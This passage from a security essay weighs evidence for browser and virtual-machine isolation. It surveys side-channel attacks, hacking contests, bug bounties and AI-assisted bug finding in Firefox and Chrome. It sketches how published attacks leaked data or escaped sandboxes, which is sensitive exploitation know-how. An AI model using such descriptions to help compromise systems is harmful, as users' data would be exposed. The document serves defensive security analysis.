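Site Isolation helps only if the secret and the attacker's code are in different processes. In *Spook.js* (2022), Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues found cases in which Chrome still put an attacker's code and someone else's data in one renderer process. Their JavaScript read the data from within that shared process at around 500 bytes per second on several Intel processors and Apple's M1, despite V8's defences against Spectre.

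In one case, the definition of a site let a page on one Tumblr blog share a process with pages from another part of Tumblr. In another, several browser extensions could share a process, and a malicious extension was able to read passwords from a password manager's memory. Google responded by giving each extension its own process. Websites can protect themselves by moving user-created pages to a separate domain or joining the public suffix list.

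Safari was more exposed because it did not isolate sites in separate processes. Kim, van Schaik and colleagues reported in *iLeakage* (2023) that a page could open another site in a new window and have it share the page's process. They used this to recover the contents of a Gmail inbox and a password filled in by a password manager. The attack worked on Macs, iPhones and iPads with Apple's own processors, and did not need a precise clock. After about five minutes of preparation, reading a 512-bit secret took roughly 30 seconds, or about 17 bits per second.

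Apple first offered a fix that put such windows in separate processes, but only on Macs and off by default. In January 2025, members of the same group published two more attacks, *SLAP* and *FLOP*, which exploit how newer Apple processors predict memory addresses and the values stored there. Both can also read data from other sites in Safari. A browser that ran each site in its own process would protect most of the data such attacks can read, even if the processor kept mispredicting.

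Spook.js and iLeakage are therefore evidence for separate processes as much as against them, because both succeeded where the browser had left two parties in the same process. They also show that process isolation protects data only from code in other processes, so a browser that puts too many parties in one process leaves them exposed to one another.

### Testing the virtual machine's boundary

Separating programs' memory does not fully protect them, because programs on one machine still share the processor. Predictions the processor learns from one process can affect another, even when the operating system gives them different memory. Flaws in some processors have also let transient instructions read data that the memory tables should have denied them. One such flaw, Meltdown, disclosed together with Spectre, let an ordinary process read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors of the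 time, until operating systems stopped mapping most of that memory into every process.

In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tested whether Firecracker's microVMs add protection against attacks of this kind. They ran known attacks on Intel servers with different combinations of defences and found that Firecracker itself offered little protection. The defences that worked were in the host's kernel and the processor's microcode (its updatable internal instructions).

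One attack leaked data between programs in two microVMs that shared a processor core, although it did not work between ordinary processes on the same machine. The recommended defences did not stop it. Another leak remained even after switching off simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. AWS replied that its Lambda and Fargate services were not affected because they use further protections. That may well be true, but a company that runs Firecracker on its own servers gets those protections only if it sets them up.

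*VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) describes an attack by a guest virtual machine on its host. The team found that processors did not fully separate the predictions learned in the guest from those used by QEMU, the host program that imitates the guest's devices. A guest could exploit this to read QEMU's memory, which can contain keys for encrypted disks. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read 32 bytes per second, so 4 KB took 128 seconds, or about 13 minutes including preparation. It worked on an unmodified system with default settings.

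The flaw affected all AMD Zen processors up to Zen 5 and Intel's older Coffee Lake processors. Linux's developers fixed it by clearing the predictions after the processor leaves a virtual machine and before QEMU runs again, which slows common workloads by about 1%. A guest that frequently uses emulated devices slows down more because it causes more switches to QEMU.

In *Rain* (2025), Hertogh and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam combined two old flaws, each of which cloud companies had defended against since 2018. On Google's cloud, they used a rented virtual machine to recover a web server's private key from another virtual machine on the same computer, which took about 14 hours on average. On Amazon's cloud, the same technique leaked some host data but not other customers' data, because Amazon keeps most customer memory out of its host kernel's reach. Google has since added defences.

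The difference between the two clouds suggests that reducing the data an attacker could read is useful protection. Amazon had done this, although it had not stopped the processor from executing instructions speculatively. Browsers separated sites for the same reason. The approach does not require engineers to know the next flaw in advance.

### Can one process still keep secrets?

Some companies still run many customers' code in one process because separate processes would use too much memory and take too long to start. Cloudflare is the best-documented example. In *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020), Varda, who designed Cloudflare's Workers service, acknowledged that isolation within a process could not fully protect against Spectre, but argued that the company could make attacks too slow to be worthwhile.

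Cloudflare's clock does not advance while a customer's program is computing, and the program cannot create threads, which it could use to build its own clock. An attacker therefore has to measure time from another computer, and network delays make the measurements less precise. Cloudflare also runs programs from customers it trusts less in separate processes from the rest, and moves a program into its own process if its behaviour looks suspicious.

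Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, some of whom worked at Cloudflare, tested these defences in *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud* (2022). They still leaked data, but at only 120 bits per hour. Spook.js leaked 500 bytes per second, about 120,000 times as fast. They also built a detector that uses the processor's performance counters to recognise likely attacks. It can tolerate some false alarms, because each one only moves an innocent program to its own process and slows it somewhat.

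Memory protection keys, which Cloudflare has added around its V8 sandboxes, may help less against transient execution attacks than against ordinary ones. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues showed in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2019) that some Intel processors let transient instructions read memory that a key should have blocked. On processors without that flaw, the keys block much of what an attacker could otherwise read.

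Compilers can also add protection. Wasmtime's compiler arranges some bounds checks so that a wrong prediction leads to a harmless address, although its developers describe protection against Spectre as ongoing research. In *Swivel* (2021), Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues rebuilt WebAssembly's checks so that they also hold during transient execution. Their work shows that SFI can be designed for processors that execute instructions speculatively, but the strictest versions slowed some programs considerably. Swivel also covers only the kinds of prediction its designers knew about.

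These attacks read data but do not change it, so SFI can still stop a faulty font library from overwriting the rest of Firefox, and the V8 heap sandbox can still contain harmful writes. If Site Isolation has kept other sites' data out of the process, a leak from the library exposes only one site's data.

A server that holds several customers' secrets in one process is in a weaker position, because its defence depends on how fast an attacker can read them. One team achieved 120 bits per hour, which is not an upper limit. At that rate, an attacker who already knew where to look would need 64 minutes to read a 128-bit key. If the customer replaced the key every ten minutes, the attacker would get only about 20 bits of each one, but they would have plenty of time to read a database password that stays the same for a year.

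## What public hacking contests show

In 2009, Google invited the public to break the Native Client validator it actually used, three years before Morrisett and colleagues proved another one correct. The contest ran from 25 February to 5 May. Google's *Security Contest Terms and Conditions* defined an exploit as a sequence of steps that used Native Client to do something its design prohibited, such as reading files without permission. An exploit that defeated one security measure counted even if others would still have contained the program.

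In Google's contest, an exploit had to work on the latest version, and Google had to be able to reproduce it. Only the first team to report a flaw got credit, and two exploits counted as the same flaw if one patch would fix both. Google released patches up to twice a week during the contest. Google's *Security Contest FAQ* explained that this protected the contestants' own computers and would make further bugs steadily harder to find.

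Each team could submit its ten best findings to a panel of nine judges chaired by Edward Felten of Princeton University. According to Google's *Security Contest Archive*, the panel included Morrisett and Bennet Yee, one of Native Client's designers. The judges gave most weight to severity, which ranged from crashing the browser to reading the user's files or running other programs. First prize was $8,192, and the five prizes totaled $16,384.

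More than 600 people entered Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009), which named five winning teams. Mark Dowd of IBM and Ben Hawkes, an independent researcher, took first place with 12 valid issues. Some were flaws in the validator, and several were type confusions, in which a program treats one kind of object as another. The second-placed team found memory errors, such as freeing the same object twice.

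Google concluded that the contest had exposed mistakes in Native Client's implementation but no fundamental flaw in its design. It took this as evidence that Native Client could become safe enough for widespread use, and said it was adding more protection, including an outer sandbox.

### Bugs in the code and flaws in the design

Dave Aitel, the chief technology officer of the security company Immunity, disagreed the same day in a mailing list message titled *The inability to deliver a secure implementation is an architectural flaw*. Threatpost's *Dowd, Hawkes Win Google Native Client Attack Contest* quoted his objection that contests provide no evidence of architectural safety. Aitel wrote that people had learned only that a minor effort could find lots of bugs, which was a bad sign. On this view, a design that programmers cannot implement safely is itself flawed, so Google could not separate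 the design from the bugs.

Later work partly supports Google. Morrisett and colleagues proved that a validator can correctly enforce Native Client's rules, so the flaws in Google's validator did not follow from the design. But their proof does not rule out memory errors in the rest of the trusted code, like those the second-placed team found.

Halvar Flake (2009), the pen name of Thomas Dullien, replied that Native Client's design could make other bugs in the browser easier to exploit. The validator approves a module's code on the assumption that execution enters it only at permitted addresses. If an attacker uses a memory bug elsewhere in the process to redirect execution, that assumption fails, and the process already contains a large amount of code that the attacker chose.

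Six years later, Dullien and Seaborn used Rowhammer to escape from Native Client. Their attack would probably not have qualified for the contest, because the rules excluded most exploits that rely on hardware failures. The rules also excluded side channels and covert channels, so the contest provided no evidence about any of these kinds of attack.

### NetTop

Google's conclusion reminded Aitel of an earlier one about NetTop, a system the US National Security Agency (NSA) built around 2000. NetTop used VMware's software to connect one computer to networks with different levels of secrecy, each through its own virtual machine. *NetTop Eight Years Later* (Meushaw and Simard, 2008) describes two attempts to break it.

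Seven NSA analysts spent ten weeks attacking VMware's software on a Linux host, with limited help from VMware's developers. They had full control of a virtual machine and could run any program in it. They crashed a virtual machine, but this did not affect the host or the other virtual machines. The analysts found "no apparent show-stopping flaws".

In the second, in 2001, fifteen NSA interns who specialised in network security spent twelve weeks looking for ways to attack NetTop over a network. The host's settings were so strict that the interns asked the NSA to relax them before starting. They also found no disqualifying problem. They considered NetTop good enough to separate neighbouring classification levels, such as Top Secret and Secret, but hesitated to recommend it for a computer that also connected to unclassified networks.

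In a 2008 presentation, VMware cited the scrutiny of NetTop as evidence of security and said there was no known attack that led to an escape from its hypervisor. The following year, Immunity began selling an exploit called Cloudburst, which let a program in a virtual machine run code on the host. Dark Reading's *Hacking Tool Lets A VM Break Out And Attack Its Host* reported that Cloudburst used a memory corruption flaw in VMware Workstation 6.5, worked with default settings and affected Linux hosts too. Another company had already released an exploit that let a guest write files on a Windows host, but only if the user had turned on shared folders.

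The analysts had tested a version from about eight years before Cloudburst, which may not have contained the flaw, so Cloudburst does not show that they missed anything. But an organisation that adopts a system like NetTop also depends on later versions, which nobody can test in advance. Flake was also sarcastic about the amount of testing, implying that some attackers would put more work than that into obtaining classified information.

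### Pwnium

Google's next contest, Pwnium, reserved its top award for attackers who fully escaped Chrome's sandbox. Google had planned to sponsor an older contest, Pwn2Own, in 2012, but withdrew because, according to Threatpost's *Google Withdraws Pwn2Own Sponsorship, Sets Aside $1 Mil. For Prizes*, contestants no longer had to reveal their full exploits to the software's makers. Pwn2Own's organisers disputed this, saying in InternetNews' *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?* (2012) that vendors always received full details of the vulnerabilities. Google said in *Pwnium* (2012) that it wanted complete exploits so that it could study the attackers' techniques and improve its defences, as well as fix the bugs.

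At the first Pwnium, in March 2012, Sergey Glazunov and a researcher known as Pinkie Pie each won $60,000, and Google updated Chrome within 24 hours of each report. Pinkie Pie won another $60,000 that October. According to Google's *Pwnium 2* (2012), the October exploit took over a renderer through a flaw in the code for SVG images, then escaped the sandbox through a second flaw in the code that passes messages between processes. Tighter operating-system restrictions would not have prevented that escape.

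In 2013 Google offered a much larger sum for exploits against its operating system, Chrome OS. Silicon UK's *Post-PWN2OWN* reported that Chrome OS was not compromised and that over £2 million in prizes went unclaimed. But Chromium's *Security Hall of Fame* lists a $40,000 award to Pinkie Pie for several bugs from that year. Google judged that the bugs could plausibly be chained together, although the exploit that came with them was unreliable. Chrome OS therefore probably came closer to being compromised than the unclaimed prizes suggested.

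Google later replaced Pwnium with rewards that researchers can claim all year.

### Pwn2Own in 2026

Pwn2Own also requires a complete escape in most categories. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), belongs to the security company Trend Micro. The rules for the May 2026 contest in Berlin said that targets would run the latest patched versions, usually with default settings. The full prize required flaws that neither the vendor nor ZDI already knew about. Each contestant had three ten-minute tries.

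The rules let some browser entries stop after taking over the renderer, for a smaller prize. For Chrome, the prize was $75,000 for taking over the renderer and $175,000 for escaping the sandbox. The schedule in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and the daily results give the following record for browsers, virtual machines and containers.

| Target | Task | Entries | Succeeded | Failed | Withdrawn | Top prize |
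|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | Escape the sandbox | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $175,000 |
| Firefox | Take over a renderer only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $50,000 |
| Safari | Take over a renderer only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $75,000 |
| Chrome | Either | 0 | – | – | – | $175,000 |
| VMware ESXi | Reach the host, then another virtual machine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | Reach the host | 0 | – | – | – | $250,000 |
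| KVM | Reach the host | 0 | – | – | – | $50,000 |
| Firecracker | Reach the host | 0 | – | – | – | $100,000 |
| Docker Engine and containerd | Reach the host | 0 | – | – | – | $60,000 each |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Reach the host | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $50,000 |

All five entries that aimed only to take over a renderer failed or withdrew. The only browser entry to succeed was the most ambitious one, in which Childs reported that Orange Tsai of the security company DEVCORE escaped from Edge's sandbox by combining four logic bugs. A logic bug is an error in a program's rules rather than in how it handles memory, so rewriting the code in a memory-safe language would not remove it. Edge uses Chromium's code, but Childs did not say whether Chrome had the same flaws.

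According to the results for the last day, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs used a memory corruption bug to escape a virtual machine on VMware ESXi and run code in a second virtual machine. On a cloud server, that second machine could belong to another customer. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, wrote that nobody had exploited ESXi at Pwn2Own until 2025. Contestants have now exploited it two years in a row, so its earlier record did not prove that it was secure.

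Nobody attacked Docker Engine or containerd directly, but two entrants escaped from containers through NVIDIA's toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. A company can therefore weaken a container by adding a privileged component to it.

Kernels did worse. All five entries against Windows 11 and four of six against Red Hat's version of Linux gave an ordinary user higher privileges, although one of the Linux entries relied partly on a known bug. These attacks began from a normal account, not from inside a sandbox, and a strict system-call filter might have blocked some of them.

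### Contests without a closing date

Google also runs ongoing programmes modelled on capture-the-flag (CTF) games, in which players prove they have broken in by retrieving a secret piece of text.

Google's v8CTF, which opened in October 2023, paid $10,000 for each valid exploit against a version of V8 running on Google's servers. Entrants could use bugs that were already public, so the programme measured how well V8's defences prevent a bug from being exploited, separately from how hard it is to find one. Winners only had to take over the process that V8 ran in, which did not require escaping the renderer's sandbox.

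Entrants to kernelCTF start with an ordinary program and try to gain full control of the system by exploiting the Linux kernel. The top reward had reached $133,337 by 2022. In June 2023, Google reviewed 42 exploits from kernelCTF's predecessor, kCTF, which had paid out $1.8 million in total. Over the previous year, 60% of submissions had attacked the io_uring interface, including every submission that got past Google's experimental defences.

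Google responded by turning io_uring off in ChromeOS and on its own production servers, and by blocking Android apps from using it, without waiting to find all its bugs. Dozens of exploits together had shown that this one component accounted for most of the successful attacks, which no single exploit could have shown. This is perhaps the most useful result of any of these contests. It also supports gVisor's policy of not letting programs set up io_uring.

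Google opened kvmCTF in 2024 for attacks on KVM from inside a virtual machine. Entrants book a time slot on a Google server and must use previously unknown flaws. A full escape was worth $250,000 at launch. Smaller prizes for partial results included $100,000 for writing to any address in the host's memory and $50,000 for reading from any address. Partial prizes can reveal that a boundary is weakening before anyone achieves a full escape. The top prize was five times what Pwn2Own offered for KVM in 2026, which may help explain why nobody entered that category in Berlin.

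### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that *n* people try to escape from a sandbox and all fail. If each has the same probability *p* of succeeding and no attempt affects another, the probability of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true success rate were above the bound, the chance of *n* straight failures would be less than 5%.

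After 30 failed attempts and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 10% (9.5% by exact calculation). This is weak reassurance, because if the true rate were 10%, ten more attackers of the same ability would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures without a success, and few contests come near that many serious attempts on one target.

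Nobody attempted Chrome, Hyper-V, KVM, Docker Engine, containerd or Firecracker at the 2026 contest, so the upper bound on the success rate against each is 100%. A large prize that nobody tries to claim is weak evidence that escapes are rare or valuable, but the formula cannot quantify that evidence.

The bound is also on how often attempts succeed, not on how many flaws exist. An attacker who already has a reliable exploit will succeed nearly every time, no matter how many people failed before it was found.

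### Why real attempts do not fit the formula

The right value of *n* is often unclear. The two NetTop studies involved 22 people, and treating them as 22 independent failures gives a bound of 13%. But the members of each team worked together, so it may be fairer to count two failures, which gives a bound of 78%. Even the count of two assumes the teams faced the same task, although one attacked from inside a virtual machine and the other studied attacks over a network.

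More than 600 people entered Google's Native Client contest, but registering took little effort, and Google did not report how many went on to attack the software seriously. Alex Radocea, one of the winners, was sure that many unknown people had looked at the code and found nothing wrong.

Contestants also sometimes find the same bugs. At Pwn2Own in 2026, 36 entries worked on stage, and 10 of them relied at least partly on a flaw that someone had already found, in some cases another contestant that week. Given this overlap, unsuccessful contestants have probably been searching the same places too, so thirty failed attempts rule out fewer flaws than thirty independent ones would.

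People usually register for Pwn2Own because they believe they have a working exploit, so the contest leaves out most people who looked for one and found nothing. Childs described the failed Safari and Firefox entries as exploits that contestants could not get working in the time allotted. An exploit that fails three times in half an hour might still be reliable enough for a criminal to use against visitors to a popular web page.

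An exploit that runs in minutes at a contest can take weeks to develop. At Pwn2Own in 2012, the French company VUPEN broke out of Chrome's sandbox in less than five minutes, according to InternetNews' *Chrome Pwnd* (2012). VUPEN's co-founder Chaouki Bekrar told a reporter that the team had spent about six weeks finding the two vulnerabilities and writing the exploits (HITB, 2012).

VUPEN also shows why people with working exploits may stay away from contests. Chrome survived Pwn2Own in 2011, but in May of that year Krebs on Security (2011) reported that VUPEN was advertising a Chrome exploit it planned to sell to government clients. In 2012 the company declined to enter Pwnium, which required entrants to give Google the full details of their exploits. Softpedia's *Government agencies that want to snoop around pay 5 times Google's bounty* (2012) quoted VUPEN as refusing to share its exploit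 with Google "for even $1 million". If government agencies paid at least five times Google's $60,000, an escape was worth $300,000 or more to them. Pwn2Own's organisers also argued, in CIO's *Google scrubs Pwnium hack contest*, that $60,000 was too little to attract the very rare exploits that escape a sandbox.

These incentives are strongest for the best exploits, because they sell for the most and lose their value once the vendor patches the flaw. A contest with modest prizes may therefore attract good researchers but not the attackers who matter most to a bank or a government.

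The contest also reached capacity in 2026. Childs told Security Point Break (*Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own*, 2026) that submissions to ZDI had risen 450% in a year because researchers were using AI tools to find bugs and write the required documents. Close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours before registration closed, and ZDI turned away people with working exploits for the first time. One rejected group had 86 vulnerabilities ready in products that included Docker and KVM, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026). The empty rows for Docker and KVM therefore do not mean that nobody had found flaws in them, though it is unclear whether any of the group's vulnerabilities would have allowed an escape.

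The official results for 2026 contain no successful attack on Firefox, although a researcher called ggwhyp had a complete one ready shortly before the contest began. The exploit went all the way from a web page to running programs on Windows. ZDI rejected the entry for lack of space, and ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla, which fixed them in Firefox 150.0.3 in the week of the contest. Childs confirmed to Security Point Break that the fix eliminated other contestants' Firefox entries.

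## What bug-bounty records show

A contest like Pwn2Own lasts a few days and can run out of places, while a bug bounty stays open all year. A bounty also offers money for disproving a security claim. Google, for instance, claims that an attacker who controls a renderer process can't run programs on the rest of the computer, and it promises to pay the first person who shows otherwise. To make that offer, Google has to specify where the attacker starts, what they must achieve and how convincingly they must demonstrate it.

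### Prices for four boundaries

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood after November 2024, set different maximum rewards for different boundaries.

| What the finder defeated | Basic report, up to | Best report, up to |
|---|---|---|
| The renderer's own code | $7,000 | $55,000 |
| The V8 heap sandbox | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Site Isolation | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| The sandbox around the renderer | $25,000 | $250,000 |

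A finder reporting a full sandbox escape could assume that the attacker already controlled a renderer. Google had invited reports on that basis since at least 2012, when the Chromium Blog listed such exploits among those that might earn a bonus. A finder who also had a way into the renderer could claim both rewards, up to $305,000 for the complete exploit chain.

Google made a similar allowance for the V8 heap sandbox by supplying a test interface that can read and write anywhere inside it, so researchers didn't need to start with a V8 bug. The top reward was the lowest of the four, which fits Google's view at the time that the V8 heap sandbox was not yet a full security boundary.

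The rewards also depended heavily on what the finder could prove. A finder who showed only that a flaw could corrupt memory outside the renderer's sandbox might get $25,000, while one with a reliable exploit that ran code there might get $250,000. Google paid only for the first report that gave its engineers enough detail to act on. It paid nothing if its own fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, found the same bug within 48 hours.

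### The first comparison of Chrome and Firefox

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined about three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, or about $1,160 each. Mozilla paid $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, or $3,000 each. Outside finders accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

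Google's and Mozilla's programmes both seemed to be good value compared with hiring full-time researchers. However, few finders could have lived on the money, and most who were rewarded received only one reward. Mozilla paid a fixed amount, while Google usually paid little but occasionally a lot. Google therefore got over two and a half times as many rewarded reports for about the same money.

Finifter and colleagues also found far more critical vulnerabilities in Firefox than in Chrome, and attributed the difference to the browsers' architecture. Chrome ran web pages in sandboxed renderers, and Firefox at that time did not. The explanation is plausible, but using severity ratings as evidence that sandboxes work is partly circular, because a vendor rates a bug as less severe if it expects the sandbox to contain the damage.

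The difference also appeared in a much larger collection of reports, which ran to September 2022. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) counted 309 critical reports for Chromium and 1,420 for Firefox, although they had about three times as many rated reports for Chromium. They warned that the two projects define severity differently. Mozilla has since made comparison even harder by reserving "critical" for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to have used.

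### A $250,000 escape

Google paid a record $17.1 million across all its bounty programmes in 2025, about 40% more than in 2024. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the number of recipients at over 700, and Fixed Intel puts it at 747. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*, just over $3.7 million of the total went to more than 100 researchers who reported flaws in Chrome.

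Google paid its maximum reward of $250,000 for one Chrome flaw, CVE-2025-4609. A researcher known as Micky reported it in April 2025, and Google patched it in mid-May. *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* (Kovacs) describes it as a flaw in Mojo, the system that carries messages between Chrome's processes. Google called it a very complex logic bug. Micky's exploit escaped the sandbox and ran a program on the computer in 70–80% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twice would succeed at least once 91–96% of the time. Tighter operating-system restrictions would not have prevented this escape or Pinkie Pie's in October 2012.

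Later in 2025, Google paid $30,000 for another Mojo flaw, CVE-2025-10201, as SecurityWeek reported. Google rated both flaws High, so severity alone does not explain why one reward was more than eight times the other. Judging by the rules, much of the difference seems to come from what the finders demonstrated.

### The surge of 2026

AI tools then changed the number of reports, the number of fixes and the prices within a few months. Chrome's security team reported in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) that by March it had received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

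Google responded in the spring by cutting its standard rewards, some to a tenth of their previous amount. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported a new base reward of $500 for a memory-safety flaw, with higher amounts for flaws that were easier to reach or exploit. A full exploit chain still earned up to $250,000, and Google expected its total spending on bounties to rise. It also asked for shorter reports with concrete proof, since anyone could now use AI to write a long and detailed one.

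The number of fixes rose even more sharply. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with fewer than 47 before. AI models proposed fixes for most of these bugs, and developers reviewed the fixes.

One of the bugs that Google's AI system found in early 2026 was a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. It let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files, so an attacker who had taken over an advertisement's renderer might have obtained a user's tax returns. In all that time, Google's testing had missed the flaw, and no one outside the company had claimed a reward for it.

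More reports do not always mean more bugs, though. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, which have a separate bounty programme. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were not valid.

Less than two weeks later, Google raised Chrome's rewards again. According to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026), the base reward for memory corruption went from $500 to $2,000. Google now pays up to $8,000 for a write or use-after-free in the renderer and a flat $5,000 for a flaw in the V8 heap sandbox. It also added rewards of up to $20,000 for serious sandbox escapes that do not involve memory errors. The 13-year-old flaw, in which an attacker could trick the browser process into reading a file, might qualify.

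### What Mozilla counts as an escape

In March, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) narrowed the definition of a sandbox escape. To earn the top reward, an attacker must now gain control of an unsandboxed process with higher privileges. Reading memory or taking over another sandboxed process does not count.

This definition leaves out some attacks that matter a great deal to users. An attacker who moves from the advertisement's process to the bank's can read the balance without escaping the sandbox as Mozilla defines it. Mozilla still rates attacks on other processes as high impact, but pays less for them than for sandbox escapes.

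Mozilla also stopped treating flaws in graphics code as full escapes because it planned to move that code into a separate sandboxed process on every operating system during 2026. Its recorded escapes could therefore fall before the new process protected anyone.

Firefox's bug counts rose for the same reason as Chrome's. In February, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox and found 22 in two weeks. Fourteen were high severity, which PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* puts at nearly a fifth of the high-severity bugs Mozilla fixed in 2025. Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model proposes a bug and has to produce a test that triggers it. With a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the system found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

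Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Outsiders had reported only 41 of the 423, so a bounty record for that month would have missed about 90% of the bugs Mozilla fixed.

Counting CVE numbers would also have been misleading, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared numbers. Its advisory credited only three CVE numbers to Claude, but three others in the same release covered 316 bugs between them. SecurityWeek inferred from the three credited to Claude that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor. Mozilla later reported that 180 of them were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

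Mozilla had the model look for sandbox escapes and let it rewrite any Firefox code that runs only in the sandboxed process. This simulated an attacker who had already taken over that process, as bounty hunters may also assume. The model found several potential escapes, including timing errors in how the privileged process handled messages. One bug allowed an escape from RLBox, the sandbox for third-party libraries, through a gap in the checks on values leaving that sandbox.

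Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if a test produces a typical sign of memory corruption. It assumes that a sufficiently determined attacker could exploit the bug, and does not usually build an exploit to confirm this. The 180 bugs are therefore not all known to be exploitable, and most would at best give an attacker control of a sandboxed process.

### Does the price measure the cost of an attack?

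The $250,000 reward paid to Micky shows that in April 2025 at least one person could build a working Chrome escape and was willing to hand it over for that amount or less. This is only limited evidence of what breaking out of Chrome costs. An unclaimed reward or contest prize would be weaker evidence.

Other buyers often pay more. In 2012, government agencies reportedly paid at least five times as much as Google. Google acknowledges in its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* that exploit brokers, who buy exploits and resell them, may still outbid it. It argues that anyone who sells to a broker must keep quiet and accept that the exploit may be used against activists or dissidents.

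Brokers and vendors buy slightly different things. A broker's customer needs a reliable exploit that stays secret, while a vendor needs only enough information to fix the flaw. Some finders will also accept less money from a vendor in exchange for public credit and a clear conscience. The broker's price is therefore closer to what an attacker would have to pay, but it also includes the value of secrecy and the broker's profit.

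Neither price shows whether an attack is worthwhile. An exploit chain that costs $300,000 is expensive if the target is one person's bank account. If an attacker can use it against 100,000 people before anyone notices, it costs $3 per victim.

Google's changes to its rewards in 2026 are the clearest reason not to treat a bounty as a measure of a sandbox's strength. Google had offered up to $50,000 for a controlled write in the renderer, but by October it offered up to $8,000 for writes there. Its top reward for bypassing the V8 heap sandbox fell from $20,000 to $5,000, even though V8's developers had been fixing known weaknesses in that sandbox. Google cut these rewards because AI had made reports plentiful and its own systems were finding many of the same bugs.

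The cost of finding a bug seems to have dropped considerably. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines Anthropic's first search of Firefox, which produced about five reports for each vulnerability that Mozilla accepted. If the search cost between $5,000 and $20,000, each accepted vulnerability cost $227 to $909. This range is only illustrative because the total cost is assumed.

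Turning a bug into an attack was harder than finding one. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write exploits. These produced two crude exploits that worked in a test environment with some of the browser's security features removed. The result dates from early 2026, and newer models may do better, but it still shows why the cost of finding a bug can't be used as an estimate of the cost of a sandbox escape.

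### Do fewer reports mean a safer browser?

If a browser has *N* flaws and people find a share *p* of them in a year, the number found is *pN*. If that number falls from 100 to 50 the next year, the browser may have half as many flaws, or people may have found half as large a share of them.

People search harder for bugs when the rewards are larger. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's bounty programme for its online services, which is separate from Chrome's. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. It received about six reports of such flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, an increase from 0.33 to 3.33 a month on average.

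Wang and colleagues found that experienced researchers had turned to more valuable targets and that the higher rewards had attracted a few very productive newcomers, so the change does not mean that Google's services had become ten times less secure. Two Google programmes that had kept their rewards the same showed no significant change. The numbers are small, and Wang and colleagues worked for Google or with it, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

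New tools can also increase the number of reports. *SoK* (2026), a study of browser flaws over the past decade, counted 59 reports of bugs in shaders, small programs that run on the graphics processor. Thirty-three of them came in 2024, mostly because one academic team had built a way to test code that nobody had tested properly before. Reports of flaws in the messages between processes rose from 3 in 2016 to 93 in 2023. The boundary between processes may have become weaker as developers moved more work across it, but researchers had also become more interested in attacking it.

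Some falls in bug reports reflect better protection. Reports of flaws in the browser's user interface peaked in 2022, then fell sharply after Google introduced MiraclePtr, which makes many use-after-frees in C++ code much harder to exploit. Google was confident enough in this defence to offer $250,128 for a way around it. But from Chrome 128, released in 2024, Google stopped counting the use-after-frees that MiraclePtr blocks as security bugs, which is partly why later counts are lower.

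For one of its defences, Mozilla has more direct evidence than a lack of bug reports, which can't show whether anyone is still trying to get past it. Researchers had reported several escapes that altered prototypes in Firefox's privileged process. Prototypes are the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one at a time and made the prototypes unchangeable by default. It later found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of its AI system, and the change had stopped all of them.

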